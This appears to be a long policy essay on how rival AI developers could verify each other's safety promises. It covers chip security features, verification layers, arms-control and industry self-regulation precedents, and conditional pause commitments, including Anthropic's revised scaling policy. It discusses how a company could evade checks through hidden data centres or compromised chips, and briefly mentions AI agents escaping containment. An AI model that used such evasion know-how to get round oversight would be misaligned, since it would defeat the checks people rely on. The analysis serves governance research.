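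All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the key, tampered with the chip or built in a weakness at the factory. The record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Without a major effort, they expect such features in AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

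However, they were considering rival governments, where the chip's designer, manufacturer and user may all work together to deceive the verifier. Two American developers that buy chips from Nvidia are in a better position, since Nvidia has little reason to help one customer deceive another. This advantage doesn't apply to Google, which designs its own AI chips.

### Layers and weak links

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the company did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has any other data centres. A company that wants to cheat needs only one weak point. If the verifier would catch 95% of false records but only 30% of hidden data centres, a calculating company will use a hidden data centre, and the chance of catching it is about 30%.

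They therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which would address all four questions if fully built:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors for power use and other physical traces, together with repeated samples of the work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence services.

If two layers each have a 60% chance of revealing a hidden data centre and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. But if both rely on the same incomplete list of chips, they will tend to fail together, and the second adds little. The human layers are useful partly because they fail for different reasons from the technical ones. Defeating a sensor requires people, and any of them may disclose it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's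 Gemini, though they expect automation to reduce the number of people a developer needs.

Individual tools usually cover only part of one layer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but explicitly leaves undeclared computing to other methods. Companies also can't use the sixth layer, because they have no lawful equivalent of an intelligence service.

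### How ready the checks are

The 2025 reports agree that most of these technical checks are unfinished. Baker and colleagues think that a determined violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also concluded that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, but they thought physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

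Spot checks have advanced furthest in the laboratory, but in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated cryptographic proofs of training as needing research and development. In August, Perrigo (2026) described the engineers working on verification as a small group in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reported in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy. He wrote that a treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools would allow them to reopen.

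Developers could start sooner with modest promises. Publishing a hash requires no new hardware, and neither does letting an inspector count chips.

### Which promises suit such checks

A technical check works best when the parties can state a promise in measurable terms, such as an amount of computing, a date or the identity of a file.

| Promise | What a check could establish | What rivals would still have to trust |
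|---|---|---|
| Stay below a computing limit | Measured use matches declared use, within a margin of error | That the count includes every chip |
| Have outsiders test the model that customers get | The tested and released weights are identical | That the tests were any good |
| Test a model for four months before release | The released weights already existed four months earlier | That anyone spent the time testing |
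| Investigate warning signs carefully | How much computing the investigation used | That the investigators wanted to find the problem |
| Keep to the limits after falling behind | Only whether the company complies now | Nearly everything |

The last two promises depend on diligence and intent, which a chip's records don't reliably show. Candour is hard to verify for the same reason. A hash can prove that a company wrote a risk report by 1 March and hasn't changed it since, but not that the report includes its writers' worst fears.

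Technical checks can only partly verify some promises. A company could show that it uses 20% of its computing for safety research, provided everyone agrees on what counts as safety research. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to customers, and measuring computing use can't settle whether work on that technique is safety research or product development.

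### The trust that remains

Even after a perfect check, the parties must still take some things on trust before the verified fact can reassure them. This residual trust covers the check itself, including the honesty of the people who run it, and the context that gives the fact its meaning.

A developer can cut the computing it uses for research without slowing down. Suppose a rival verifies that a developer has cut its research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%. If the developer's researchers have meanwhile found methods that need less than a third as much computing, they may be advancing as fast as before, even though the rival will conclude from a correct measurement that they have slowed down. Baker and colleagues expect improving algorithms to make violations easier over time, so a fixed limit on computing will gradually restrain developers less.

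Verification is still worthwhile, because a rival can more easily believe that a company has listed all its chips than believe everything it says about its plans. On-site evaluators can supply some of the missing context, for example by asking why a job's label changed. The rival should then estimate how likely the remaining assumptions are. If it is 95% sure that the measurement is right and, given that, 80% sure that the measurement reflects a real slowdown, this evidence should make it about 76% confident that the developer has slowed down.

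### The standard from arms control

Arms controllers have long accepted that they won't detect every violation. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, negotiators chose limits they could check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos and see submarines under construction, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Each side had more than a thousand launchers, so a few hidden ones would hardly have mattered, and building enough to matter would have taken years. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads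 on each missile, and both countries later added more.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, bans an entire class of weapons but has no verification regime. A laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and satellite images cannot show which it is making. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiations to add a verification regime collapsed in 2001.

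A limit on large training runs resembles SALT, because data centres are big, expensive and slow to build. A promise not to pursue a dangerous line of research is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. But satellites are less useful for checking AI than they were for checking missiles. Harack and colleagues point out that governments can observe the broad shape of each other's computing and power infrastructure without permission, but need each other's cooperation to learn what the computers are doing.

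The comparison with arms control is weakest on the time available to respond to a violation. A superpower that discovered a hidden missile still had its own arsenal, so the cheater had gained very little. A developer that discovers a rival's secret training run after six months has no comparable protection and may already be too far behind to respond. For AI, even a small violation may therefore be significant, and the time to respond may be short.

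Companies are in some ways easier to verify than Cold War governments were. They buy or rent much of their equipment from outsiders, who keep records of what they delivered. Their staff are also freer to leave, since an AI developer can dismiss or sue an engineer but cannot stop its engineers from joining a rival. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

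## How rivals and auditors check promises in other industries

Companies in older industries have also had to rely on promises from firms they could only partly observe. American nuclear utilities, chemical makers and sugar refiners each set up a body to monitor their own members. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the largest American banks have government examiners working in their offices. These arrangements differ in who saw the evidence and what happened after a bad finding. Researchers have measured at least some of the results.

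### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then each American nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to officials quoted in *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994). The accident persuaded the utilities that a disaster at one could ruin the rest, so that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

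*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes INPO's methods, which the commission was considering as a model for offshore drilling. A team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant, where they also watched the crew handle simulated emergencies. Engineers from other companies therefore saw much of how a utility ran its reactors.

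Their chief executives saw much less. INPO gave its full findings on a plant only to that utility's chief executive and the site's managers, and it removed the plant's name before sharing any lessons with other utilities. But once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

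A bad grade also raised a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants that INPO rates highly. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing the insurer's cover for damage to its plants.

INPO could also turn to a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. INPO explains its current rules in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule, it first tells the utility's managers, and if they don't report the matter to the NRC, INPO makes sure somebody does. If a member ignores its advice, INPO can go to the chief executive, then the board, and finally suspend the company's membership.

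The best-known test of these powers came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. Claims Journal (2010) credits INPO's success to private reviews and the involvement of chief executives rather than to federal authority. At Peach Bottom, however, more than two years of private pressure alone had not worked.

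American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal. *Changing Business as Usual* also reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined it, leaving no comparison group, and other things changed as well. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance to the opening of electricity markets and the sale of plants to specialised owners. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid. The damage had been growing for years, despite visits from both INPO and the NRC.

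### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. At the end of the 1980s the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The code on pollution, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Every year each member sent the association a self-assessment signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members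 called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work without penalties. Some scholars expected it to, because chief executives would shame laggards in meetings and companies would absorb new norms and learn from each other. Others expected dirty companies to join to look clean, and members to sign the codes without carrying them out. In that case, membership would make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad.

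The results supported the pessimists' view. Among about 1,500 companies, members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole, according to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association replied that it had since modernised the programme.

Companies that join may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The size of the estimate depends on how well their method separates the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, but its direction matches King and Lenox's result.

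The same two researchers came to a very different conclusion about accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership reduced them by about two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, so the company gains by following good advice on preventing one. Reducing legal emissions costs the company money and mostly benefits its neighbours. AI developers may be quick to adopt each other's methods for keeping agents contained, since an escape embarrasses the company that allowed it, but they have less to gain from copying a rival that slows down.

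From 2005 the association required members to hire accredited outside auditors, who visited headquarters and plants. Members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), compared members' plants with non-members' plants before and after the change. Pollution fell in both groups, but certification made no statistically significant difference.

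One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. A company had to show that it had procedures for setting goals and measuring progress, but it did not have to meet any particular level of emissions. Still, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard that was the model for the new scheme, and both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did.

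### The Sugar Institute

In the sugar industry, competitors did much of the checking themselves. At the end of 1927, the companies that refined nearly all of America's cane sugar formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used detailed notes on the institute's weekly meetings to reconstruct how it worked.

Refined sugar is almost identical from one company to another, so refiners had competed on price, often through secret discounts. A refiner might keep its official price but offer a favoured customer a rebate, free storage or cheap transport. Under the Institute, each refiner announced its own price openly and promised to make no secret exceptions. The Institute did not set prices or limit output. The members then standardised their other terms of sale, one by one, and abolished discounts for large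 orders. These changes left refiners fewer ways to disguise a discount and gave a competitor who heard about an unusual deal better reason to suspect cheating.

Refiners could bring their suspicions to the meetings, where the members worked out whether anyone had cheated. A refiner that planned to do something unusual could also explain it there beforehand, so that its competitors did not mistake it for a breach. When circumstances changed, the members could agree on what their rules now meant.

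Some sugar refiners still cheated. In Green and Porter's theory of cartels, and in the history of the railroad cartel, suspicion of cheating could set off weeks of general price war. The sugar refiners retaliated much more mildly, and their agreement survived. Genesove and Mullin conclude that it raised prices. Refiners who worried about prosecution may have kept some things out of the notes, but the notes are still among the best records of how competitors police each other.

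The refiners succeeded at their customers' expense. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled that the Institute had broken competition law. The Court objected to the steps the refiners had taken together to enforce their publicly announced prices, not to the announcements themselves. The Institute had also given its members statistics on production and stocks that it kept from buyers. An effective method of monitoring promises can therefore support a harmful agreement as well as a useful one.

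### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to submit a private auditor's report to the state's pollution regulator every year. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, describe an experiment with 473 factories that tested a different system. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

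1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors whose measurements agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

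Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem had been their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

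The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group's, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

A simple calculation shows why the new rules changed the auditors' behaviour. Suppose a client is worth 10 units a year to an auditor and will leave after an unfavourable report. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor 10 units, and making up a reading costs nothing. If a lottery assigns auditors, honest reporting no longer loses the client. An auditor might still make up a reading to save 2 units' worth of work. But if engineers recheck one reading in five and bar anyone they catch, making one up costs the auditor, on average, a fifth of its earnings from future assignments. That loss outweighs the saving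 if those earnings are worth more than 10 units.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. More inspection does not always work. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a later experiment in which the same four economists arranged for government inspectors to visit randomly chosen factories more often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and inspectors rarely found any on the extra visits.

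### Examiners inside banks

When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, it compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he told Global Security Mag (2026), noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice.

Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. Federal law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Banks fund much of this supervision through general fees, but a bank cannot pick its examiner or dismiss one who is too strict. If examiners find a problem, they can lower the bank's confidential rating, demand a fix or recommend a formal order. Their agencies can impose fines and remove executives. Other banks do not see the findings.

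Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, but grew as fast and earned as much.

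John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found the reverse effect when supervision weakened. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its supervisory staff. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than others and failed more often.

Examiners have nevertheless missed large problems in banks where they worked every day. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its London office. *The New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners worked at the bank at the time, but none in that office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had also left information about the trades out of its reports to its regulator.

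To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo staff opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. According to a review by the bank examiners' own agency, the examiners learned in 2010 that about 700 employees had complained of such practices. They did not follow up on the complaints, and the agency did not fine the bank until 2016.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while under Federal Reserve supervision. It had grown very quickly and invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at comparable banks, and were planning to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk. But they had not pushed the bank hard enough to act. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the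 bank closed the next morning. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems, so a faster response would have helped more than a higher chance of detection.

### What the working arrangements had in common

The table compares the five cases with the position of AI developers at the end of 2026. For Gujarat, it describes the experimental system.

| | Shared fate | Regulator in reserve | What follows a bad finding | Who pays the checker | What the checker examines |
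|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Yes, with power to close plants | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | All utilities together | Operations at similar plants, against common standards |
| Responsible Care | Moderate | Only ordinary environmental law | Very little, at least in the early years | Nobody at first, later each member | Management practices |
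| Sugar Institute | Strong | None | Mild retaliation by competitors | The refiners together | Prices and terms for a uniform product |
| Gujarat auditors | Weak | Yes, with power to close factories | Penalties from the regulator | A central fund | Emissions, against a legal limit |
| Bank examiners | Moderate | The examiners work for it | Demands, lower ratings, formal orders | Mostly the banks, through general fees | Accounts, risks and management |
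| AI developers | Moderate | Weak | Bad publicity, questions from the board | Varies, and some assessors take no payment | Different things at each company |

Shared fate, where one company's failure hurts the others, helps to explain why companies create a system of checks, but it does not make the system effective. INPO's members understood that, in the words of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". This gave them a reason to pay for inspections and to be hard on each other. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation, but it did not make them reduce their pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Better audits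 worked in Gujarat even though the factories there had no particular interest in one another's behaviour.

In the three arrangements that worked best, bad findings had consequences companies wanted to avoid, companies could not choose or dismiss their own checkers, and the checks were specific enough for two competent people to reach much the same answer. Early Responsible Care lacked all three conditions. Bank supervisors can impose strong sanctions, but they did so too late at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, and only the Gujarat case involved a controlled experiment.

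A regulator seems especially useful when private pressure fails. The sugar refiners managed without one because each could punish a cheater by matching its discounts. INPO usually works through embarrassment and advice, but a utility that ignores it knows that the NRC can close its plant. That threat probably often works without the NRC having to carry it out, which would explain why people in the industry tend to credit the chief executives.

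### Which conditions AI developers meet

A catastrophe caused by one AI company's model would harm other developers and probably lead to rules for all of them, but smaller failures can help competitors. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to a competitor. In 1979, a nuclear utility's customers could not switch, so other utilities gained nothing from its disgrace.

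No regulator can yet back AI assessors the way the NRC backs INPO. Illinois has gone further than California's Senate Bill 53. Its Senate Bill 315, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. But American regulators do not license training runs as they license reactors. Insurers don't put much pressure on developers either. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that insurers were still waiting for governments to decide whether to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

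The Illinois law lets each developer hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to do. METR avoids part of this conflict of interest by taking no money for its risk assessments, but it needs access to do them, and each developer decides how much access to give and whether to renew it. An assessor that works with only two or three frontier developers would lose much of its ability to do its job if one of them dropped it, so even an unpaid assessor can have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

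INPO deals with this problem by charging every utility a fee based on how many reactors it runs. INPO's directors are utility executives, and critics have asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. But no single utility can threaten to take its business elsewhere. A fund that all AI developers paid into would offer the same protection, provided developers could not withdraw their money or cooperation after a bad report.

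Brundage and colleagues call for research on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with firms that audit American public companies. This would be similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. AI assessment does not yet have back-checks. If METR reports that Anthropic's monitoring works, for example, no second team routinely repeats the test.

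Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where plenty of auditors could measure smoke. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they specialise in different risks. But even a lottery among three qualified teams would stop a developer from rejecting a team over what it found the year before.

Staffing is less of an obstacle than Krell suggests. An INPO team of 20 that spends two weeks at a plant puts in 40 person-weeks there every two years. METR's six people at Anthropic would exceed this in seven weeks of full-time work. Their task is harder because they have to work out what to look for, and the systems change while they are looking. INPO's inspectors visit similar plants and have decades of records to compare them with.

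AI assessments also lack a common set of facts. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a different task at OpenAI, and nobody can combine their reports into a grade that could be compared with one for Google DeepMind. If one company's assessors reported three weaknesses and another's reported ten, a chief executive could not tell which company was safer. The AEF-1 standard makes the conditions of assessments easier to compare, but it does not settle what assessors should measure.

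Some of the facts developers might check are already as simple as a sugar price. Two yes-or-no examples are whether the released weights match the tested ones and whether a company told an affected organisation about an incident within three days. Other facts, such as whether a company investigates warning signs properly, are closer to the management practices in Responsible Care. An assessor who certifies only that a company has an investigation procedure could repeat that programme's mistake.

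### Mature technology and the absence of a race

A sceptic could object that the successful cases are weak evidence about AI. Engineers had long understood sugar refining and smoke measurement, and by 1979 they knew how a well-run reactor should behave. None of these companies expected a lead of a few months to decide the future of its industry. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, do not fully understand their systems, and some think the winner of the race could keep its lead permanently.

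The point about technology is only partly right. Both groups of factories in Gujarat used the same kinds of equipment, so mature technology cannot explain why one group's auditors told the truth and the other's did not. The chemical and banking industries were also mature, but their checks failed. American nuclear power was in poor shape when it founded INPO, with reactors idle about 40% of the time and companies that were not used to working together.

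It is easier to agree on what a checker should measure in a mature industry. The oil spill commission expected this to be a problem in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities, keep moving to new locations and worry that inspectors will pass secrets to competitors. It still recommended a safety body that would adapt INPO's methods and be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the Petroleum Institute. Companies can therefore copy the form of a successful model while dropping a condition that made it credible. OpenAI's critics said something similar about its first embedded assessments.

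AI developers could copy only part of INPO's system because they need to keep secrets from each other. A utility does not lose customers when an engineer from another utility learns how it schedules maintenance, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn enough to speed up OpenAI's next model. AI developers therefore need assessors who do not work for a rival. They could still copy INPO's practice of telling other chief executives less than it tells the company under review.

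The part of the objection about the race is stronger. A nuclear utility that neglected safety saved some money but did not take over its neighbours' territory. Its gain from a breach (g in the earlier calculations) was small, and most of the danger came from carelessness rather than ambition. A sugar refiner that gave a secret discount did take customers from its competitors, but they could match the discount and win the customers back, so mild punishment was enough because no lead lasted.

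INPO also did not need to act quickly. It inspected each plant every two years, and more than two years passed between its first serious reports on Peach Bottom and the shutdown. In the earlier example with monthly periods, a three-month delay was enough to make cheating on an AI agreement worthwhile. Even experienced supervisors with full access can act too late when a problem develops faster than their procedures, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. AI assessors would need continuous access and the authority to raise an alarm within days.

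INPO continued to work after states opened their electricity markets and many American utilities began to compete with each other. By its own account in the NRC report, members still share their operating experience promptly, and INPO expects them not to use its information for competitive advantage. But the utilities had already cooperated for almost two decades by then, and they were competing to sell electricity from existing plants, not to reach a new technology first.

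These cases therefore give the most support to agreements that a developer would gain only modestly or temporarily by breaking, such as promises to run agreed tests, contain AI agents, protect model weights and report incidents. They give much less support to an agreement on the pace of AI development. The sugar refiners and the railroads did restrain competition within their own industries, but they gave up sales that they could win back later. None of these companies had to pass up a lead that might have become permanent.

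## Writing an agreement around what can be seen

Developers can do little about what a rival hides, but they can choose what to promise each other, when the promises take effect and what happens if one suspects another of breaking them. These choices affect how much verification an agreement needs.

### Promises that wait for other promises

Some safety measures are expensive for a developer and achieve little if it adopts them alone. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, recommends a conditional commitment for such measures. The developer promises to adopt the measure if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explains how they could give that assurance.

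Anthropic came close to this in a June 2026 essay about AI systems that build their own successors, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

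If every developer makes only conditional promises, nobody may ever have to act. Suppose A and B each promise to slow down once one other developer has, and C promises to slow down once both A and B have. All three can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. If A slows down first, B has to follow, and then C has to as well.

An agreement can break this deadlock without requiring any developer to go first. As with the windfall clause, each developer could sign separately, with the terms taking effect on a fixed date after the last signature. No signatory would then have to comply while another is still deciding, although one may still cheat later.

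A vague condition can also cause a deadlock, because a developer can always reply that it has not yet seen enough evidence. If a developer promises, "We will delay our next large run once you have convinced us," its rival can't know when it has done its part. The developer could instead promise, "We will delay it once an assessor we both accept has found you within the limit for two months." The rival then knows what it has to do, and everyone else can tell when the first developer must keep its promise.

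### Anthropic's new conditions for a pause

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version, which said the company might relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

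The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it now only recommends the most demanding measures to the industry as a whole, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

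- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
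- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable", roughly, if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept an appendix on competitors.

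The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a rival is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown, which may well be the usual situation. A single competitor is enough to free Anthropic from the second commitment if it is careless, or if it is careful but cannot prove it. If four competitors are all safe, and each has a 90% chance of being able to prove it, Anthropic will have strong evidence about all four only 66% of the time.

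Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

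There is a good argument for making commitments conditional in an assurance game. A developer that will match its rivals' restraint gives them a reason to be careful, which it would not do by pausing regardless. But the rivals must know what would satisfy the condition. The appendix does not define "strong evidence", and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. If Anthropic went ahead with a dangerous model, outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its word, because they would have to prove what it had believed about its competitors.

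Williams and Freund, both at GovAI, first disliked the change but later came round to it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act, while a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention. They also worry that companies that copied the old policy will now weaken theirs. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

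They were persuaded because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a pledge the company would not keep, and they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Someone who thought Anthropic was more likely to keep the old pledge will think it gave up more. Many readers had taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so those readers have some reason to be sceptical of the new conditions.

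### Terms that need less insight

Small steps limit what a cheat can gain from one breach and make it easier to start an agreement. Suppose A delays a training run by one week, B does the same, and they double the delay each time both have kept their word. They reach 16 weeks after four doublings, and neither has risked more than one step beyond what the other has done. But a patient cheat would match all the short delays and break the longest. The steps therefore have to stop growing before a cheat would gain more by breaking one than by keeping the rest of the agreement.

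Promises should also refer to facts that somebody can date or count, as in "we will not start a run above this amount of computing until 90 days after giving notice". A fixed limit restrains developers less as their methods improve, so it should expire, perhaps every six months, to make them revise it.

An intermediary can protect developers' secrets by inspecting their work closely but telling the other parties very little. Charnock and colleagues list the options for publishing an assessment, from a bare statement that it took place to a detailed report. Rivals could instead receive one of three verdicts: within the limits, outside them, or unable to tell. The third verdict prevents a developer that refuses access from appearing to comply. Short verdicts also keep the parties from learning how far ahead a rival is, since that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

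The parties then rely on a conclusion without being able to see the evidence for it. Each party should have to approve the intermediary, and a second team should repeat some of its checks.

The agreement can also require an inquiry before anyone retaliates. The sugar refiners held such inquiries at their weekly meetings, but AI developers could ask the intermediary to investigate a suspicion without their staff having to meet.

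### Three developers and a training threshold

Suppose three developers agree on the following terms:

1. Before starting a training run above an agreed amount of computing, a developer notifies the intermediary, which tells the other two that a run is planned and when.
2. The developer waits 90 days before starting.
3. Every quarter the intermediary compares each developer's records of computing with its notices and gives the others one of the three verdicts.
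4. If somebody starts a large run without notice or too early, the agreement ends.

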